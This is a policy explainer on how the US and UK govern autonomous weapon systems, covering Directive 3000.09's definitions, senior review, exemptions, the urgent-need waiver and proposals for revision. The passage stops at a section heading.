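# How Western armed forces govern and operate autonomous weapons

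## What autonomous weapons are and what governing them involves

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further decisions by its operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and destroy radars. Western governments are now buying many more, often as cheap armed drones, and are rewriting the rules for using them. Officials, lawyers, engineers and commanders govern these weapons, each controlling a different stage between the first design and the aftermath of an attack.

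### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. (The department, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The directive categorizes weapons by who selects the target, where selecting means only identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

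A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking potential targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to the target. A "fire and forget" missile is therefore semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it after launch. Some of these missiles switch on their seekers only in flight. For these to count as semi-autonomous, the crew must launch them so that the seeker will probably detect only the intended targets.

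In an autonomous weapon, software selects the targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous because it fires without anyone's approval. The 2023 version of the directive replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", but as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changed.

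Many writers speak of a "loop" instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes a person as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. "Out of the loop" is slightly misleading, because someone still decides to launch the weapon, and where, when and why. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" concerns those decisions rather than manual control of each shot.

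Whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not depend on how advanced its software is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

### Familiar weapons and hard cases

Many warships carry a radar-directed gun as their last defence against missiles. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds, too little time to approve each burst, so they can switch the gun to an automatic mode and supervise it. The crew of a Patriot battery, an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can approve each launch or let the computer engage whatever meets the criteria unless they intervene. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International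 Humanitarian Law* (2026), accepts that forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. It worries that forces are now loosening those limits.

| Weapon | What a person does | What the software does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Switches it on, watches, can stop it | Selects and fires at incoming missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous |
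| Patriot battery, crew approving launches | Approves each engagement | Tracks and ranks threats | Semi-autonomous |
| Patriot battery, automatic mode | Watches, can stop it | Selects and engages threats | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars | Launches it towards an area | Finds and attacks a radar | Autonomous |
| Loitering munition with a pilot | Selects the target | Follows the target in the final dive | Semi-autonomous |
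| Drone that loses its radio link near the target | Selects the target beforehand | Steers the last few hundred metres | Semi-autonomous |

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until a target is found, and as the table suggests, the name is little guide to who selects the target. Operators controlled early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, are harder to classify. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The hardware can do more than the operating procedure permits, so a change of procedure could move the weapon into a different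 category.

A drone that steers itself after jamming can also be hard to classify. If the pilot picked out a truck before the radio link failed, the software is only finishing an attack that a person chose. But if the software loses the truck and switches to another vehicle, the drone is then acting as an autonomous weapon, because no person selected the new target. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, came close to this. Ukrainian operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could correct its course without a signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets.

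Groups of targets raise a similar problem. Under the American definitions, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a particular model of tank, which is too general. A hypothetical case in Just Security involves a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

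Outsiders may not be able to tell how autonomously a weapon was operating when it was used. A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data link to its operators, against retreating fighters and supply convoys. Some analysts called this a use of a fully autonomous weapon, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

Decision-support systems fall outside all three categories because they find or recommend targets but do not release weapons. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). One of the paper's current examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, detects vehicles and structures, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Directive 3000.09 applies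 only to weapon systems, so it does not cover such software.

The two kinds of system are clearly distinct on paper, but the difference can be small in practice. An officer who approves a list of recommended targets after a few seconds' glance is formally in the loop, but may contribute very little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Wood and colleagues still want to keep the two kinds apart because a criticism of one will not always apply to the other. That seems right. Better sensors would help a homing drone whose camera mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they would do much less for a staff that has stopped checking the targets it is given.

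### Why definitions differ, and why it matters

Which weapons a rule covers depends on how it defines them. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) divide existing definitions into two groups. The "standard" view, which they attribute to the Pentagon, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many others, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The "demanding" view adds conditions, such as that the weapon can understand intentions or change its own internal states.

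Britain's 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Neither the Harpy nor an automatic ship's gun would have met this definition, which allowed the Ministry of Defence to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the wording served a political aim. Britain has since replaced it with a less demanding definition.

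They also criticize the standard view as too broad. It covers landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile interceptors, and read literally it might cover combat dogs, or a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. The Pentagon avoids some of these results by excluding mines and cyber capabilities from Directive 3000.09, whatever they can do. A rule's scope therefore depends on its exemptions as well as its definition.

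Lundgren and Wood's main example of the demanding view is a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and that exerts kinetic force. They object that this leaves out weapons that use electronic jamming or cyberattack. They also argue that nobody could properly test a weapon that rewrites its own program while deployed, so the definition would prejudge the debate by making every autonomous weapon illegal. The second objection looks overstated, since Taddeo and Blanchard say only that such a weapon "may" be able to change its own rules.

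Lundgren and Wood propose a base definition that drafters can add to. The base is close to the American definition, with two changes. The weapon must be machine-based, which excludes dogs, and it must be able to select and engage targets "if properly functioning", so that a broken weapon does not escape regulation. Drafters then add the features that matter for their purpose, such as the degree of autonomy, which functions are automated, whether the targets are people or objects, or whether the weapons operate in swarms. This would certainly help people avoid misunderstanding one another, but it would not settle much between governments, because a binding rule has to specify particular features, and states that now disagree over definitions could disagree over those.

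The United States defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. The working text that governments negotiated at the United Nations in 2026 instead covers systems based on what they are capable of doing, whatever their purpose, according to the chair of the talks in a UN transcript from September. The chair added that a weapon is not exempt because people chose the class of targets in advance. A drone that could select its own targets, but whose users always approve each attack, may therefore be semi-autonomous under the American definition and still fall under the UN text, which has no legal force so far. The ICRC wants to keep that text broad. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats the definition as the foundation of every later provision and puts finer distinctions into the rules themselves,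 such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Why the war in Ukraine made autonomy urgent

Ukraine had fewer tanks, guns and aircraft than Russia and turned to cheap drones, which now account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, September 2026). Most of these drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which is an obvious target. Jamming is often worst close to the target, where the pilot most needs the video, and software that can finish the flight alone makes jamming much less useful. Mother Jones (2026) reported that many drones in the war now carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without any operator.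 Autonomy can also allow larger attacks, because the supply of pilots limits the size of an attack when every drone needs its own. Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator. Western forces that expect to fight under heavy jamming, and against opponents with large numbers of drones, have concluded that they need some autonomy of their own.

### The steps a weapon passes through

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars and attacks them unsupervised. The first step is policy approval, in which senior officials decide whether the force should have such a weapon at all. In the United States they do so before development and again before fielding, although supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt. Lawyers then conduct a weapons review to check whether the force could lawfully use the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol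 I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

Testers have to find out whether the munition can tell a military radar from a civilian one, and whether it still can when the enemy uses decoys. Buyers decide how many to order, how quickly, and on what terms the manufacturer may alter the software. Operators train with it, and ought to learn its weaknesses as well as its controls. During targeting, a commander chooses the area, time window and type of target, and judges the risk to civilians. If the munition hits something its operators did not mean to hit (an unintended engagement), investigators have to work out why. Auditors and legislators oversee the whole process from outside. The US Congress, for example, requires a yearly report through 2029 on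 the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

These stages do not always happen in order. A substantial change to the munition's algorithms, targets or operating environment can require more testing and, under American policy, a new approval. Purchase and testing also increasingly overlap. Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative of September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which weapons to buy in quantity. Work that one group skips can also leave a problem for the next. If nobody has tested the munition near an airport, for example, the commander asked to use it there has little basis for judging how it will perform.

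### Two meanings of readiness

People who say Western forces are not ready for autonomous weapons can mean nearly opposite things. Some mean that slow procurement keeps forces from using these weapons in large numbers. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this complaint in September, when he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Two officials used the same standard in an October letter describing Project Agincourt, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. Companies that sell the weapons have an obvious interest in defining readiness this way.

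For others, readiness is the ability to keep the weapons under control, and a force that fields them before it can test and supervise them is not ready, however many it owns. Humanitarian and human rights organisations usually mean this, as do many lawyers who work on the subject and the auditors of the US Government Accountability Office. The auditors' October 2026 survey of ten military AI projects found three where officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Legislators have reason to ask about both kinds of readiness. The questions that the Congressional Research Service suggests to members of Congress include whether to speed up or slow down the development of these weapons, and whether the present reviews are good enough.

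The two meanings are sometimes compatible, since a commander has little use for a weapon that attacks the wrong things. They conflict over speed, because every extra test or approval delays delivery, and over how much error to accept. Even the American control policy does not demand the least possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. The Department of Defense asks that unintended engagements be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the mission still succeeds, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

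## How the United States approves an autonomous weapon

The US military normally needs two approvals from senior Pentagon officials for a new autonomous weapon, one before formal development starts and one before troops receive it. The Pentagon calls this senior review. Directive 3000.09 lists what the officials must check, exempts several kinds of weapon, and lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

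Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in November 2012, and a 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that later rewrote the directive, calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). In January 2023 he told reporters that the department revised it because every directive must be reissued, updated or cancelled after ten years. In a later article, he adds that the old text confused people. Many inside the Pentagon believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons, while some campaigners seemed to think that the department was stockpiling them.

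The revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). It added ethical principles, a flowchart and an advisory working group, but hardly any new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for weapons limits, told the magazine that the changes gave project managers a "green light" because they could now see which criteria they had to satisfy. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, also thought the old procedure was hard to use because it did not explain whom to approach or how to begin.

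The directive covers weapons from design to use, whether they apply lethal or non-lethal force. It does not cover unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023) that other policies deal with cyber weapons and that the department saw no need to add them.

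### Rules for every weapon with autonomous functions

Much of the directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording has not changed since 2012. The directive deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

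Horowitz takes "human judgment" to mean that a person makes an informed decision before force is used and is accountable for it, but need not approve each target. He imagines a future air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the attack and a pilot launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, finds a target with computer vision and destroys it. Nobody can call the missile back after launch, but Horowitz thinks the commander and the pilot have supplied the human judgment, just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. He thinks an autonomous tank would be harder to approve, and would probably need closer oversight and a narrower mission, because it would meet a much greater variety of situations and targets.

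That is a reasonable way to apply the standard, but the text sets no minimum. It does not say how old a commander's decision may be, or how much may change on the ground before someone has to decide again. The closest rule, which the 2023 revision extended, requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A commander could still choose very wide bounds.

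The testing rules require "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that failures will be rare and limited. The 2012 text used "ensure", which Scharre notes was a stricter requirement. No test programme could really have met it. The rules apply however the department buys the weapon. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data, and test again when the software changes.

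Interfaces must make clear to a trained operator which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's, report the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The underlying technology must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre connects this requirement with the spread of neural networks, whose workings are often hard for even their developers to understand.

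Weapons that use AI must also follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One requires engineers to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can stop after launch, is hard to reconcile with this requirement. The department might answer that it would withdraw a faulty type of missile from service, but that would not protect people from one already in flight. KJZZ reported that the office that helps teach staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

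### Weapons exempt from senior review

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles, ships, aircraft or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, and that target only objects;
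- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's electronics.

The second group includes the automatic guns that warships have carried for decades. The 2012 version of the directive exempted such defences only if they were in the same place as the people they protected, so that somebody could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons controlled from elsewhere over a network. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, a distant operator cannot see what is happening or intervene, and concluded that the weapon may keep firing. That conclusion is debatable, because the exemption covers only weapons that an operator can stop before they do unacceptable damage, and a weapon that has lost its link may no longer qualify. But the directive should have said what the weapon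 must do when it loses its link.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is wider still, because it does not require an attack of any kind. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a great deal depends on the word "defending". In his example, the army gives a robot dog carrying supplies an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the robot wanders near enemy tanks, it may fire on them even if no senior official has reviewed the weapon, provided that it does not target people. Yet tanks usually have people in them, and a drone over enemy territory could treat nearly any weapon below it as a threat.

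Exempt weapons must still pass the department's ordinary legal, safety and testing reviews, though the Pentagon is speeding up some of them. In autumn 2026 it issued a memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Many of these weapons probably fall under the exemptions for defence. According to the official release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Safety officials may not repeat a review of the same system for the same use unless something has changed enough to create a new risk. Anyone who refuses a request to use such a weapon must give reasons in writing.

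The 2023 revision also required the department to record each decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that purchasing officials must tick. Before 2023, nothing in the purchasing process made them consider whether a weapon needed that review. But nobody outside the programme necessarily checks the decision, because the advisory working group gets involved only when a service asks for its opinion.

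### What the reviewers must see

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. All three officials in each review must approve the weapon. The table below summarizes the criteria in the Department of Defense text.

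| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the interface, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Time and area | The weapon keeps to its commander's limits, or else stops or consults an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things other than the target | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
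| Failure, tampering and hacking | The design reduces the likelihood and the harm | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the interface and switch functions off |
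| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The intended use is consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The criteria for fielding a weapon mostly require evidence that the developers' earlier promises have been met. They do not repeat the check on bystanders, although testers must consider the consequences of an unintended engagement. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive does not contain any.

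Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be shown to meet. He is mostly right about the written rules, since lawyers and testers have to examine every American weapon anyway. The review mainly adds a requirement that named senior officials take responsibility for the answers.

The timing of senior review depends on how formal development and fielding are defined. Formal development begins after the early design and prototyping stage, so laboratory work, prototypes and experiments need no senior review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments, and includes putting a prototype into operation. A manufacturer could therefore enter an autonomous weapon in Project Agincourt's competitions and exercises without senior review, but a unit that took the same prototype into combat would be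 fielding it.

A working group of officials advises the reviewers. Its members come from the offices for policy, purchasing, research, testing, AI and law, and from the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving members of the forces. They have no vote on approval, but they can tell a service whether its weapon needs senior review and help it prepare. Kallenborn thought the group useful because an undersea drone and an armed robot dog pose such different risks, but said that much would depend on who sat on it.

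### The urgent-need waiver

Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text listed these officials with "and", but the new text uses "or". Scharre infers that, at least in theory, one official can now make the request without the others' agreement. Human Rights Watch calls the waiver a loophole that the revision should have closed.

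The provision is one sentence long. It does not define "urgent", set how long a waiver lasts, or require the department to review the weapon later. It allows the department to waive the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the approvals, but not the rules that apply to every weapon. A weapon with a waiver must still go through testing and legal review, and its design must still allow for appropriate human judgment. But the service no longer has to convince three senior officials that all this has been done properly. In a war, when a service is impatient for the weapon, that may be the most important check.

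### Two loitering munitions

Suppose the US Army wants to buy two loitering munitions that look identical. The operator of the first watches its video, picks out a truck and confirms the attack, and the software then steers the munition into the truck. The second flies to an area its operator has marked on a map, compares its camera images with stored images of military vehicles, chooses a vehicle and attacks it.

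Under the directive's flowchart, the piloted munition goes straight to the ordinary purchasing process because the army intends it only for semi-autonomous use. The hunting munition does not qualify for that exemption, and no earlier approval covers it. It is not used to defend crewed platforms, bases or uncrewed vehicles, and it cannot count as non-lethal because it carries explosives. It therefore needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding. A supervisor who could call off bad attacks would make it safer but would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

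Before development, the army would have to show that the hunting munition can stay inside its area and stop searching when its time runs out. It would also have to explain how the munition's design and planned use deal with the civilian trucks likely to be there. If the reviewers approved it for attacking tanks in a desert and the army later wanted to use it against supply trucks near a town, it would have to go through senior review again because the targets and the environment would be substantially different.

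Suppose the manufacturer offers an update for the piloted munition. When jamming cuts the video link and the chosen truck disappears behind a building, the new software will look for another military vehicle nearby and attack it. The airframe, warhead and operator's controls stay the same, but the munition now has a mode in which it is meant to select a target itself. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't cover weapons with such a mode, however seldom crews use it. The directive also explicitly requires review of autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The army would need approval before formally developing the update and again before installing it for operations.

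Most updates would not have this effect. If the new software only drew boxes around likely vehicles on the screen, or followed the operator's chosen truck more reliably, a person would still choose the target.

The hardest case is a munition whose software can choose targets but which the army intends to use only with an operator's approval. Anduril's Altius drones reportedly work this way. The army could reasonably claim the exemption for such a weapon, because the exemption depends on intended use. Commanders in the field could not then drop the approval requirement on their own, because the directive forbids them to use or modify weapons outside the exemptions without specific authorisation. But a changed setting or standing order is far easier to overlook than a new missile, and the directive relies on the people who make the change to report it.

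### No ban and no human in the loop

The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon, including autonomous weapons that attack people. However, all three exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons are limited to those that target objects, so a weapon meant to target people would always need that review unless the deputy secretary waived it. Horowitz thinks such a weapon would be much harder to justify than one that attacks ships or aircraft, especially if it had to judge whether someone was a combatant. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" because it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as officials follow the rules.

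Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The phrase is not in the text, and Horowitz says the drafters left it out on purpose. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already pointed out the omission before the revision, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The mistaken belief that the directive requires a human in the loop has persisted inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

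The official may have meant only that some person always orders the mission, which is true but is not how most people understand the phrase. As a description of the directive, the statement is wrong. Horowitz complains that officers who believe in this imaginary rule hold back from developing useful weapons. The mistake might also falsely reassure people worried about civilian casualties. Horowitz would stop using the language of loops and speak of human responsibility for the use of force. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because the United States did promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions.

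### Which weapons the Pentagon has reviewed

In 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review for those that did.

After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped saying whether any autonomous weapon had gone through the review process. Reporters asked repeatedly that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A spokesperson replied that the department is always evaluating which reviews potential systems need, but "cannot comment" on the process for any particular weapon. Asked whether silence was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add. The only hint came from a senior Pentagon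 expert on autonomy, who said at a conference in August 2023 that "we have started that process" and that the details were classified.

The Pentagon has an understandable reason to keep quiet about individual weapons, since the fact that a missile can choose its own targets would interest an enemy. It is harder to see what an enemy would learn from the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected or changed a weapon, or whether the waiver is a rare exception or the usual route. (Congress receives some information through the annual report that it requires.)

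Just Security wrote in July 2026 that a natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and that there were no reports to the contrary. It added that the Pentagon had never directly said so. That reading seems to infer too much from the text, which describes how to get such a weapon approved but not whether anyone has done so.

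### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security.

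By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department had not published an updated directive. It may be late, or it may have issued one without releasing it, since the memorandum does not require publication. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one available to the public.

The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. The update must allow for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the administration's wider policy. Parts of that policy favour speed. Officials are to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the preamble blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Other parts would support strict controls, because they require systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and rigorously tested. The policy makes commanders responsible and accountable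 but does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". The drafters of the new directive could defend applying that definition to each weapon in flight, or accepting correction between missions as enough. The first reading could make the directive stricter than the present one, and Horowitz's unstoppable missile might not comply. The second would change little.

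The order worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. He warned in the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire as well as harm to civilians. Gallego told NOTUS some days later that Hegseth's office had not replied.

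Horowitz was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is partly justified, since a commander does not want a drone that might attack friendly vehicles, but the incentive is weaker when the people at risk are civilians on the other side.

Yearly reviews can help policy keep up with a fast-moving field. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said that a new policy on AI may be outdated within six months. But a weapon can take years to develop, so the criteria may change between its two senior reviews. Frequent revision also makes it easier to loosen the rules without much notice. A critic quoted in Small Wars Journal observed that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without Congress's approval.

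### Proposals for the revision

The most ambitious proposal, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, would extend the directive beyond drones and missiles to the software that commands them. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing after the June order, argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile itself. Armed forces increasingly use software that combines reports from many sensors, chooses a target and assigns a weapon to it. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic detectors. Bondar and Mande expect such software to select and engage targets without an operator soon.

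Such a program could order a cheap drone to fly to a set of coordinates and explode. Examined alone, the drone looks like a simple guided weapon, because the program selected the target. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough in principle to cover the two together, because it depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But the directive also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", and a project manager could argue that the program is merely battle-management software. Bondar and Mande would remove the doubt by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software that directs it, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

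The paper is right about the gap but less clear about how much software the directive should cover. Its definition includes only software that can act without an operator, but elsewhere it says the directive would cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could include a program that merely recommends targets to an officer. Sending every such program to three senior officials would soon overwhelm them. It would also conflict with the paper's argument that the United States should experiment faster because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat. With the narrower definition, the change might save time, because officials could review one command program instead of every type of drone it controls. They would still have to decide which of the program's frequent updates were substantial enough to need another review.

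Just Security sees no need for an overhaul and would keep the three existing categories, with tighter definitions. It mainly criticizes the term "specific target group", the group of targets an operator can select while the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The 2023 revision defined the term for the first time, which Scharre considered its most important clarification, but the definition leaves some questions open. In the article's case of the swarm and the scattered tanks, letting the drones hunt the tanks one by one would arguably break the link to the operator's decision. It would also be unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the attack would answer for an unlawful strike. The article does not suggest a precise limit. One option would be for the operator's selection to lapse after a fixed time, or once the group has dispersed.

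This may affect more weapons in the near future than the CSIS proposal, because whether a swarm needs senior review depends on how loosely its developers can interpret "group". If "the tanks that were in this valley" counts as a specific enough group, they can give a weapon a good deal of freedom and still call it semi-autonomous. Just Security also recommends that the Pentagon clarify how it classifies AI agents that plan an operation and carry out several of its steps, so the two proposals overlap on command software.

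Some members of Congress want to go further than either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". The Senate's version would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS it does not explain what that judgment would consist of. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted that the House bill is sparer and leaves more to the Pentagon, and that the new rules faced an uncertain path through Congress. Horowitz is confident in the directive but thinks that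 a law establishing the human role in decisions about force is one place where Congress could make a difference. A later administration could not remove such a requirement just by reissuing a directive.

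## What Britain and other allies require of the human operator

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American standard, this does not require a person to approve each attack. The ministry has since written more detailed duties for the people who design, buy and use military AI. Some other allies' written rules look stricter but exclude fewer weapons than they seem to.

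### Live supervision or preset limits

Under the 2022 policy, people can either supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand, such as where it may search, for how long and for what. The ministry argues that preset limits can amount to rigorous control, and that requiring live supervision in every case might needlessly restrict the forces. It gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

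Britain's Ministry of Defence decides case by case how much autonomy a weapon should have and what kind of control it needs. Its default is "human-machine teaming", in which people and software divide the work, and it rejects the idea that a more autonomous weapon is necessarily more capable. It says that forces mostly want speed and accuracy, which software can often provide without making difficult judgments.

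The ministry will not reject a weapon at the concept stage because of its autonomy. It compares AI with electricity, since the planners of a major new system first decide what it should do and deal with electrical safety during design and manufacture. The ministry concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and the main difference seems important. Unlike wiring, an autonomous weapon's software can choose targets, so the amount of discretion it is given is part of what the weapon does. A team that waits until late to decide how much discretion to allow may find that it has already designed the weapon around one answer.

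### The promise not to build fully autonomous weapons

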